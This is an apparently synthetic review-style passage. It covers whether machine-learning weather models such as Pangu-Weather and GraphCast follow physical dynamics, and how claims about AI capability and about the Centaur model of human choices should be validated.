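When the team replaced the temperatures at all 37 of GraphCast's levels, the model produced winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. It did not do this when they left the top 11 levels unchanged. The failure shows that GraphCast has no general safeguard against impossible weather, but it is weak evidence about the model's ordinary forecasts, because the published forecasting set-up covers ten days at most.

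The successes show that these models link temperature and wind, but not that they do so through the chain of causes physicists describe. Someone with a large enough archive of weather maps could also link the two by finding the days with the most similar temperatures and copying their winds. Hakim and Masanam's motionless low is a better test of whether a model follows the causal chain, because an archive would contain almost nothing like it.

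Diggikar and colleagues also say that the results confirm Charney's conjecture that temperatures determine the winds even in the tropics. Two of the models recovered tropical winds well, but this is evidence about the atmosphere only if those models represent the tropics correctly, and the test was partly meant to find out whether they do. A physics-based study in 2000 found that tropical winds improved little unless the temperature errors were unrealistically small. The new result doesn't contradict that, because the inserted temperatures had no errors relative to the reference.

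### Why passing every check may not be enough

A model could pass all the checks described so far and still follow the wrong laws. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally. Each physical check rules out some false laws of motion, but unless the checks together determine the true law completely, the laws that remain may include some that are very different from it. Physical checks can therefore leave a model underspecified, just as test data can.

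Their example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, with position $q$ and momentum $p$:

$$\dot q = p, \qquad \dot p = -q, \qquad \text{energy} = \tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$$

Plotted against each other, $q$ and $p$ trace a circle once every $2\pi$ units of time. A model that runs 10% too fast traces the same circle, conserves energy and has the right symmetry, but by the time the real oscillator completes five cycles, the model is on the opposite side of the circle. A second model, which adds a little friction to both equations, has exactly the right period but steadily loses energy. Neither an energy check nor a period check would catch both errors on its own.

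Lassen and colleagues use "dynamical fidelity" to mean a model's agreement with how its target actually changes. They propose testing it one process at a time. Experts choose the relevant quantities, and a search through the reference data finds which of them predict what happens next. The researchers fix these relationships before they test any model.

They applied this to the Northern Annular Mode, an index of how strongly winds circle the Arctic, at heights of roughly 16 to 20 kilometres. They took 772 winter dates on which the index was near normal and searched ERA5 for earlier conditions that predicted where it went next. They kept 672 of more than four million combinations of conditions. A combination might be a certain pattern of wave activity followed by a certain wind. For each combination they kept, they compared the index's average course in ERA5 with its average course in forecasts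 from the same dates.

| Average error, days 6–10 | FengWu | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °C | 1.76 | 2.17 | 2.29 |
| Average course of the index | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

FengWu had the lowest ordinary forecast errors at every range. It also followed the index best for the first three days, but by day ten it was the worst of the three models. The ranking also depended on how sharply the index fell. GraphCast did better than FengWu on sharp falls (0.27 against 0.33) and worse on slight ones (0.13 against 0.09).

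This is good evidence that a low overall error doesn't guarantee accuracy about a particular process. The evidence that Pangu-Weather is the most faithful model is weaker, because the 672 conditions all draw on the same 772 dates and so are far from independent. Most of those dates also fall within the training data of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Lassen and colleagues add that the relationships are predictive and not necessarily causal, and that some depend on up to a month of earlier weather that the models aren't given.

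### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested what these models have learned by training two identical networks, based on Pangu-Weather's design, on the same data. One learned to predict the weather one day ahead, and the other to predict it one day earlier. When each network was run repeatedly on its own predictions, the first kept its anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.1 days into the future, and the second for 6.5 days into the past.

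A physics-based model can't do this, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and running the equations backwards makes them grow. When heat spreads through a material, a ripple in temperature with wavenumber $k$ shrinks as $e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$, and backwards in time it grows as $e^{\kappa k^2 t}$. If a ripple halves every hour, running the equation backwards for a day multiplies any error of the same wavelength by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. A ripple with half the wavelength decays four times as fast, so its error grows by a factor of $2^{96}$, and rounding errors alone soon swamp the calculation.

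The result might have occurred because ERA5 continually absorbs new observations, so the team repeated the experiment with data from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that runs without observations. Networks again predicted the past, although the gap between forecasts and "backcasts" was larger. None of these networks showed the butterfly effect, whether predicting forward or backward in time.

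### The Lorenz 96 experiments

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves a little like weather. Eight slow variables $X_i$ stand for large-scale weather around a circle of latitude. Each is linked to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, which stand for small-scale processes. In its usual form, the equation for the slow variables is

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2}) - X_i + F - k\sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j}$$

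The first term passes activity around the circle, $-X_i$ acts as friction, $F$ is a constant push, and the last term is the effect of the fast variables.

The team trained twelve networks with the same design and loss function. Six predicted forwards and six backwards. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the program that solves the equations. Giving a network fewer variables or longer intervals is a form of coarse-graining. The extremes were very different:

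| Training data | Forecasts of the slow variables | Backcasts | Growth of tiny errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variables, every tenth step | Accurate | Skilful | Slow, at a rate that doesn't depend on size |
| All variables, every step | Error about seven times as large | Blow up | Fast, and faster for smaller errors |

The networks with complete data behaved more like the true system but predicted its slow variables worse. Every network makes a small error at each step, and in the complete system the fast variables make that error grow quickly. A network given only the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones without their rapid error growth. Errors in its slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true equations.

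Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore propose that coarse-graining of the training data explains the accurate forecasts, the missing butterfly effect and the ability to predict the past. ERA5 contains no individual clouds or gusts, and a network with a 24-hour step is given only one state a day. The experiments also weaken some rival explanations. Training on squared error can't be the main cause, because all twelve networks used it and some showed butterfly-like error growth. The absorption of observations into ERA5 can't be the main cause either, because it has no counterpart in Lorenz 96 or PlaSim.

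Pangu-Weather's developers had released separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which allowed a partial test on real weather. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour network, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, but forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

The number of steps may also explain the shorter range. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps with the 24-hour network and 240 with the one-hour network, so the one-hour network has many more chances to make an error. In Lorenz 96, networks given only the slow variables still behaved mostly like the coarse ones when they took ten times as many steps, so the number of steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation there. No such comparison exists for Pangu-Weather. The one-hour network also generated more variation at the smallest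 scales than ERA5 contains. Errors in physics-based models grow fastest where it is raining, but the network's errors did not always do so. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the error growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

The results show that making a model more physically realistic can reduce its skill, but FuXi's conservation schemes improved both. Where accuracy fell in these experiments, it was because the model included fast processes that amplify a network's own errors. Correcting the global totals of water and energy adds no such processes.

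### The whole atmosphere or its large-scale part

Whether the missing butterfly effect is a fault depends on what the model is supposed to represent. If the target is the whole atmosphere, the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather misrepresents it in an important way. The model has too little energy at small scales, tiny errors in its starting conditions grow too slowly, and networks like it can run backwards in a way that the real atmosphere can't.

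If the target is the large-scale weather of the next week or so, leaving out small, fast processes looks more like a sensible simplification. Physics-based modellers have done something similar for decades by removing sound waves from their equations. By this standard, Pangu-Weather does well, since it predicts large-scale patterns accurately and responds realistically when they are disturbed. It is also adequate for forecasting those patterns, though not for forecasting typhoon strength.

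But some errors still matter when the target is narrowed to large scales. Suppose a space agency wants to know how much longer forecasts would last if satellites measured the atmosphere ten times more accurately, and then ten times more accurately again. This is a question about large-scale weather, and the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather would give the wrong answer, because in that model each tenfold improvement extends the forecast by about the same amount of time. In the real atmosphere, the small scales limit how far ahead anyone can predict the large ones. The fault matters less for forecasts that start from errors as large as today's.

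The large-scale pattern is also an incomplete state, so two atmospheres that share it today and differ only in their clouds and gusts can have different weather the week after next. A correct model of the large-scale part should therefore give a range of outcomes, with the right probability for each. Pangu-Weather gives a single outcome. The probabilistic models come closer. In Chen and colleagues' test, these models' large-scale forecasts spread apart at about the same rate as those of the physics-based ensemble. The probabilistic models may represent the large-scale part of the atmosphere fairly well even though they misrepresent how energy moves between scales.

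Researchers have begun to use similar networks to simulate the climate over decades, often training them on daily averages or on grids about 100 kilometres wide. The target then includes how the atmosphere responds to changed conditions, such as more greenhouse gas, and the detail lost through averaging or coarse grids may affect that response. In idealised experiments, learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside forcing.

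## Claims that name an ability or a mental process

Meteorologists can check a pressure forecast against a barometer, but no instrument shows whether a language model can reason, or whether a program that predicts people's choices thinks the way people do. Psychologists call a property like this, which they can only infer from behaviour, a construct. Construct validity is how well a test's results support a claim about the construct the test is meant to measure.

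Suppose a language model solves 90% of the logic puzzles in a test. The claim "it scores 90% on this test" requires only a correct answer key and an accurate count. The claim "it can reason" also covers problems outside the test, so it requires evidence that the puzzles are a fair sample of reasoning and that the model didn't succeed some other way, such as by having seen the answers in training. The claim "it models human reasoning" requires a comparison with people. If people solve 70% of the puzzles, a model that solves all of them is a poor model of human reasoning, and so is a model that solves 70% but fails on the puzzles people find easy.

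### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists disagree about how to justify inferring a construct from a score. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three of their accounts and asks which suits language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct, such as reasoning ability, gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations. To test the claim that a language model can reason, researchers first list which abilities should correlate with reasoning and which should not. A leading theory of human abilities divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. It also predicts that good reasoners tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Emotional intelligence should be largely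 unrelated to reasoning. The researchers then give many language models tests of all these abilities. If the scores correlate as predicted, the researchers have some reason to call the reasoning score a measure of reasoning.

Language models pass this check more easily than people do, because larger models do better at almost everything. If two test scores each correlate at 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard methods from human testing often extract an "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for size. In Kearns's alternative, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to a large set of leaderboard results, it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing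 method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. If a model scores very well on reasoning but badly on working memory, one of the tests may be faulty, or the relations between abilities found in people may not hold for language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI benchmark design is still immature.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane proposed judging the argument that leads from a score to an interpretation and a use. Someone might argue that a model's score on the logic puzzles shows it can solve new puzzles of the same kind, that this ability extends to legal reasoning, and that the model should therefore be allowed to check contracts. Each step needs its own evidence: a score on newly written puzzles, a test on legal cases, and a trial on contracts with known mistakes.

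*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes how such an argument can fail. An employer has a system that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so accurate forecasts don't show that the system measures diligence. The paper contrasts this with a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors define that disease clinically and it leaves visible signs, so there is good reason to think the system's labels mean what they appear to mean.

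Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2004. A test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To apply this to the logic puzzles, researchers could look for a part of the network that does the reasoning and weaken it. If the puzzles measure reasoning, scores on them should then fall, while scores on simple recall of facts should stay about the same. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict at present, because researchers studying the insides of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers.

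Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. It doesn't require showing that reasoning exists inside the network, and it gives more guidance than Messick and Kane's on what "reasoning" means. That choice is sensible for comparing models on a leaderboard. But a claim that a model works out its answers instead of recalling them is about causes, and correlations between scores can't establish it. Models that had memorised the tests for both reasoning and working memory would also show the predicted correlation between the two scores. Borsboom's standard is the right one for that claim, even if nobody can meet it yet. A lawyer who only wants to know whether to trust the model with contracts doesn't need to apply it.

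### Having a capability

In *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin ask what a test of capability should detect. Roughly, they answer that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when trying. Much of the paper explains what "trying" could mean for a machine. On this view, if a model answers a logic puzzle with a poem, that doesn't show it can't solve the puzzle, because it wasn't trying to. A single lucky success isn't enough to show that it can, since it would have to succeed reliably.

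In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished performance, which is what a system does on an occasion, from competence, which is its underlying capacity. For example, a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines are often unfair because the two face different constraints. If people see a picture for a tenth of a second while a network processes every pixel, a difference in their scores may be weak evidence of how either recognises objects.

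In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim instead of the test. A score on a mathematics benchmark might support the claim that a model can solve problems on mathematics tests, or that it can reason more broadly. Researchers using the framework identify which kinds of validity matter most for the claim and check whether the available evidence covers them.

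Even with the claim fixed, the same answers can lead to different conclusions about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score rests on a theory of capability, though evaluators seldom state it. Most benchmarks report the share of correct answers, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many standardised exams, estimates an ability $\theta$ from the formula

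$$\Pr(\text{correct answer to question } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta-b_i)}}$$

where $b_i$ reflects the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Take two questions with $b = 0$, one with $a = 2$ and the other with $a = 0.5$. A model that gets only the first right and a model that gets only the second right both score 50%. But the ability that best fits the first model's answers is about 0.86, and the one that best fits the second's is about −0.86.

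Other theories split ability into skills and specify which skills each question needs. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open-source language models on eight tasks. Under one theory, poor film recommendations could only mean poor social reasoning. Another included a lack of general knowledge as a possible cause, and it produced markedly higher social reasoning scores from the same answers. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is correct for every purpose. They recommend that evaluators say which theory they use and, where possible, check whether their conclusions hold under others. A claim about a model's "social reasoning" that fails this check depends as much on the evaluator's assumptions as on the model.

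### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

Claims about Centaur, a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments, vary widely in strength. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 experiments into text, covering 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done up to that point. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

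They tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose data they had held out. They measured the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a model assigned to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Centaur averaged 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and a collection of established psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice.

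Centaur also did better than these alternatives on experiments outside its training data, such as a familiar task with a new cover story and a three-option task whose closest match in the training data had two options. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the psychological models because each had to use one set of parameter values for all participants, while psychologists usually fit such models to each person. For the three-option task, those values came from the two-option task. Still, the results are strong evidence that Centaur predicts people's next choices well in many text-based experiments.

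### From the preprint to *Nature*

The team subtitled their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, "a foundation model of human cognition". In the title of the 2025 *Nature* paper, they replaced "of" with "to predict and capture". In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that no existing model captured the whole human mind, and presented predicting behaviour as a first step towards one that would. In the published abstract, they called it a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, report that the team originally claimed to have built the first true unified model of human cognition and toned this down for publication.

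The change was only partial, since the main text of the *Nature* paper still calls Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. Others went further. Helmholtz Munich, the lead authors' institute, made the strongest claim in the title of its press release, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who had no part in the study, told *The New York Times* that Centaur does these tasks "just like a human subject", according to APS's *Members in the Media*.

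| Wording | Evidence it would require |
|---|---|
| Predicts behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words (2024 and 2025) | Accurate predictions for a wide sample of new experiments, including some that critics choose |
| Simulates behaviour in any such experiment (2024 and 2025) | Free-running choices that show the same effects as people's choices |
| "To predict and capture human cognition" (2025 title) | For "predict", accuracy on new people and tasks; for "capture", either the same or evidence about mental processes, depending on what the word means |
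| "A foundation model of human cognition" (2024 subtitle, 2025 main text) | Evidence that Centaur's internal steps correspond to people's, including their limits on memory and learning |
| A unified model of cognition (2024, according to Orr and colleagues) | The same, and evidence that one set of mechanisms accounts for many different tasks |
| "AI that thinks like us" (press release) | Evidence that the processes match in general, not only in laboratory tasks |

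The held-out scores are relevant mainly to the first row. They can't support a claim about "any experiment", because the team chose the new experiments itself and the text format excludes many others. The word "capture" obscures the largest gap between the evidence and the claim, because a reader can't tell whether it means more than "predict".

### Predicting one choice and producing a hundred

Investigators can test whether Centaur simulates people only by letting it run freely, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a real participant's. Good predictions do not guarantee that it will behave like a person in such a run.

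Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, until the rates swap after the fiftieth choice. The person picks A five more times, notices the change, and then picks B for the remaining 45 choices. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, or 99%. It misses only the switch, which is what the experiment was designed to study. If the rule makes the choices itself, starting with A, it picks A every time. It can expect only 50 payouts, while the person can expect 77 (40 before the swap, one in the next five choices and 36 after that).

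The rule predicts so well because the person's real choices keep correcting it. Once the person chooses B, the rule predicts B. A free-running model does not receive these corrections.

Making the rule less rigid doesn't solve the problem. If it repeats the last choice with a probability of 98/99, it switches about as often as the person, but at random times. If it starts on A, its chance of choosing A falls gradually, to 68% on the fifty-first choice and 57% on the hundredth, with no sudden drop after the swap. Yet its negative log-likelihood on the person's choices would be 0.056, far better than the 0.69 for guessing.

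Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a similar rule to explain the problem and then tested Centaur both ways on three tasks:

| Task | Predicting the next choice | Running freely |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal: two options whose payout rates swap halfway | Better than Llama | Adapts weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all; Llama adapts better |
| Horizon: people explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one | About as good as a specialised psychological model | Doesn't show this effect, or people's growing preference for the better option |
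| Card sorting: people infer a hidden rule that changes without warning | Worse than a specialised model | Worse than a specialised model, with many more errors than people make |

Centaur predicted well on two of the tasks, but its free-running behaviour on them was poor. On card sorting, which was not in its training data, it did relatively badly at both prediction and free-running behaviour.

The reversal result needs some care because the choices that Centaur predicted came from a simulated learner, not from people. After each payout $r$ (1 or 0), the learner moved its estimate $V$ for the chosen option halfway towards $r$. It then chose option A with probability

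$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.5(V_A-V_B)}}$$

The estimates stay between 0 and 1, so even when they differ as much as possible, this learner picks the worse option about 8% of the time. It is much less steady than the person at the slot machines, and predicting it well is not the same as predicting people well. But Centaur's free-running failure doesn't depend on the simulated data. In some runs, Centaur chose the same option almost throughout, whereas people usually adapt within several choices.

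The two teams disagree about how much Centaur explores on the horizon task. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run freely, and reported an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. This is weak evidence that Centaur chooses as people do, since different patterns of choices can earn the same reward. But they also found that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people did, which conflicts with Namazova and colleagues' finding. Binz and colleagues estimated how much extra value each simulated participant placed on gaining information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better option. Applying both measures to the same simulated choices would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or from the simulations.

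Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on the two-step task. Participants choose one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, they choose an alien who may give them treasure. Suppose a rocket flies to the less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the same rocket again, while someone who considers where the rockets usually fly will choose the other one, because it is more likely to return them to that planet. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and others mix the two. Centaur's free-running choices showed the same range.

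So Centaur sometimes behaves like people when it runs freely, but a psychologist who tried out a new experiment on it before recruiting participants could not know whether they would behave the same way.

### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues think that better simulations would still not make Centaur a model of cognition. They call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Existing theories of the mind, such as the computer models Soar and ACT-R, specify mechanisms for memory and learning that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories that get easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce such a pattern, given suitable data. We therefore learn little about how minds work from its success. If it failed, nobody would know whether to blame the data, the training method or the network's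 design, and the failure would not refute any theory of cognition.

Binz and colleagues have evidence that Centaur is specific to people. In one study, participants had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the human players' moves 64% of the time and the artificial players' only 35%, a gap like the one in the original human study. But this result concerns Centaur after training on human data. Orr and colleagues object to the method, which they say would have worked about as well on data from creatures with very different minds.

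Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested the finished model more directly in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They reported that Centaur could recall lists of up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Limited short-term memory is among the best-established facts about human cognition, so this result counts heavily against calling Centaur a model *of* human cognition. It counts much less against the claim that Centaur predicts choices in tasks that require little memory.

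Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did not do the same task. In one experiment, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a button for one colour but not the other. Centaur received sentences such as "You see colour1 and press nothing". Firestone warned about this sort of mismatch. Testing whether people behave the same way in the text version as in the original could resolve the question, but nobody has done so.

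Their complaint about the model's size is less convincing. They calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, which suggests that it could have memorised the choices. But Centaur's developers trained only about 105 million of its parameters, or roughly ten per choice, and tested the model on people whose data was not used in training.

### Scoring cognitive plausibility

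In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the inference from human-like output to human-like processes. They try to replace it with a score for cognitive plausibility, which combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$0.5 \times \text{structure} + 0.25 \times \text{generality} + 0.25 \times \text{performance}$$

On the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.96 for performance, 0.37 for generality and 0.17 for structure, which gives 0.42 overall. The structure score measures how many mechanisms from theories of human learning a model shares. Centaur got credit for keeping information available during the task, but not for having a human-like memory limit, updating its estimates after each reward, or calculating where each rocket is likely to go.

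The missing memory limit fits with Bowers and colleagues' result. The other two zeros are harder to justify, because Da Pelo and colleagues inferred them from Centaur's design without examining its internal activity. Centaur's weights stay fixed during a task, but its activity changes as the transcript grows and might contain running estimates of each alien's value. Researchers found a board encoded in the activity of the Othello networks and showed that the networks used it, although nothing in their design provided for one. Probes and interventions could test Centaur for value estimates in the same way.

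Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that a good fit to human choices does not require Centaur's special training. They gave five newer language models a file describing the two-step task's payouts. Their negative log-likelihoods were between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a psychological model. But the file included which aliens would give treasure on the current turn, which no participant could know. When the researchers removed this information, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, hardly better than guessing. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an ordinary language model could match Centaur's predictions under fair conditions. The slot-machine rule is still enough to show that the ascription fallacy is a fallacy.

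Comparisons with brain scans have the same limitation as any probe. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity during the two-step task better than Llama's did, and they described Centaur as more aligned with human neural activity. Orr and colleagues reply that both the brain and the network have to keep track of the task, so one can help to predict the other even if they work in different ways.

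Da Pelo and colleagues added a comparison in which general-purpose language models wrote out activity levels for 14 brain regions. The models' patterns had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with people's, but the researchers had shown the models an example pattern, and they may have done little more than copy it. Copying could produce a high correlation because some regions are reliably more active than others. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results aren't comparable with Centaur's correlation of about 0.37, which came from a different procedure.

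### A tool for finding explanations

The language model Centaur can be useful to psychologists even if it doesn't think the way people do. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

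This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did. The team found that in all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had chosen the product that a more reliable expert had liked, even though it had fewer good ratings. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new model 71.7.

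Centaur showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where the rule went wrong. The explanation is a short formula that psychologists can read, criticise and test on new participants. Using Centaur in this way doesn't require it to reach its predictions by a human-like process.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, including Binz, 2026) recommends using models like Centaur in roughly this way. It still says that such models can produce choices that are often hard to tell from people's, but warns that they may rely on shortcuts, drift towards an average participant or fail under new conditions. It advises researchers to treat the models as a source of hypotheses, challenge them with tasks designed to expose shortcuts, and keep checking them against human data. The paper doesn't respond to Namazova and colleagues' results in detail, but its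 proposal depends on a weaker claim about Centaur than the 2024 subtitle made. The study of product ratings supports the proposal, but it is only one success.
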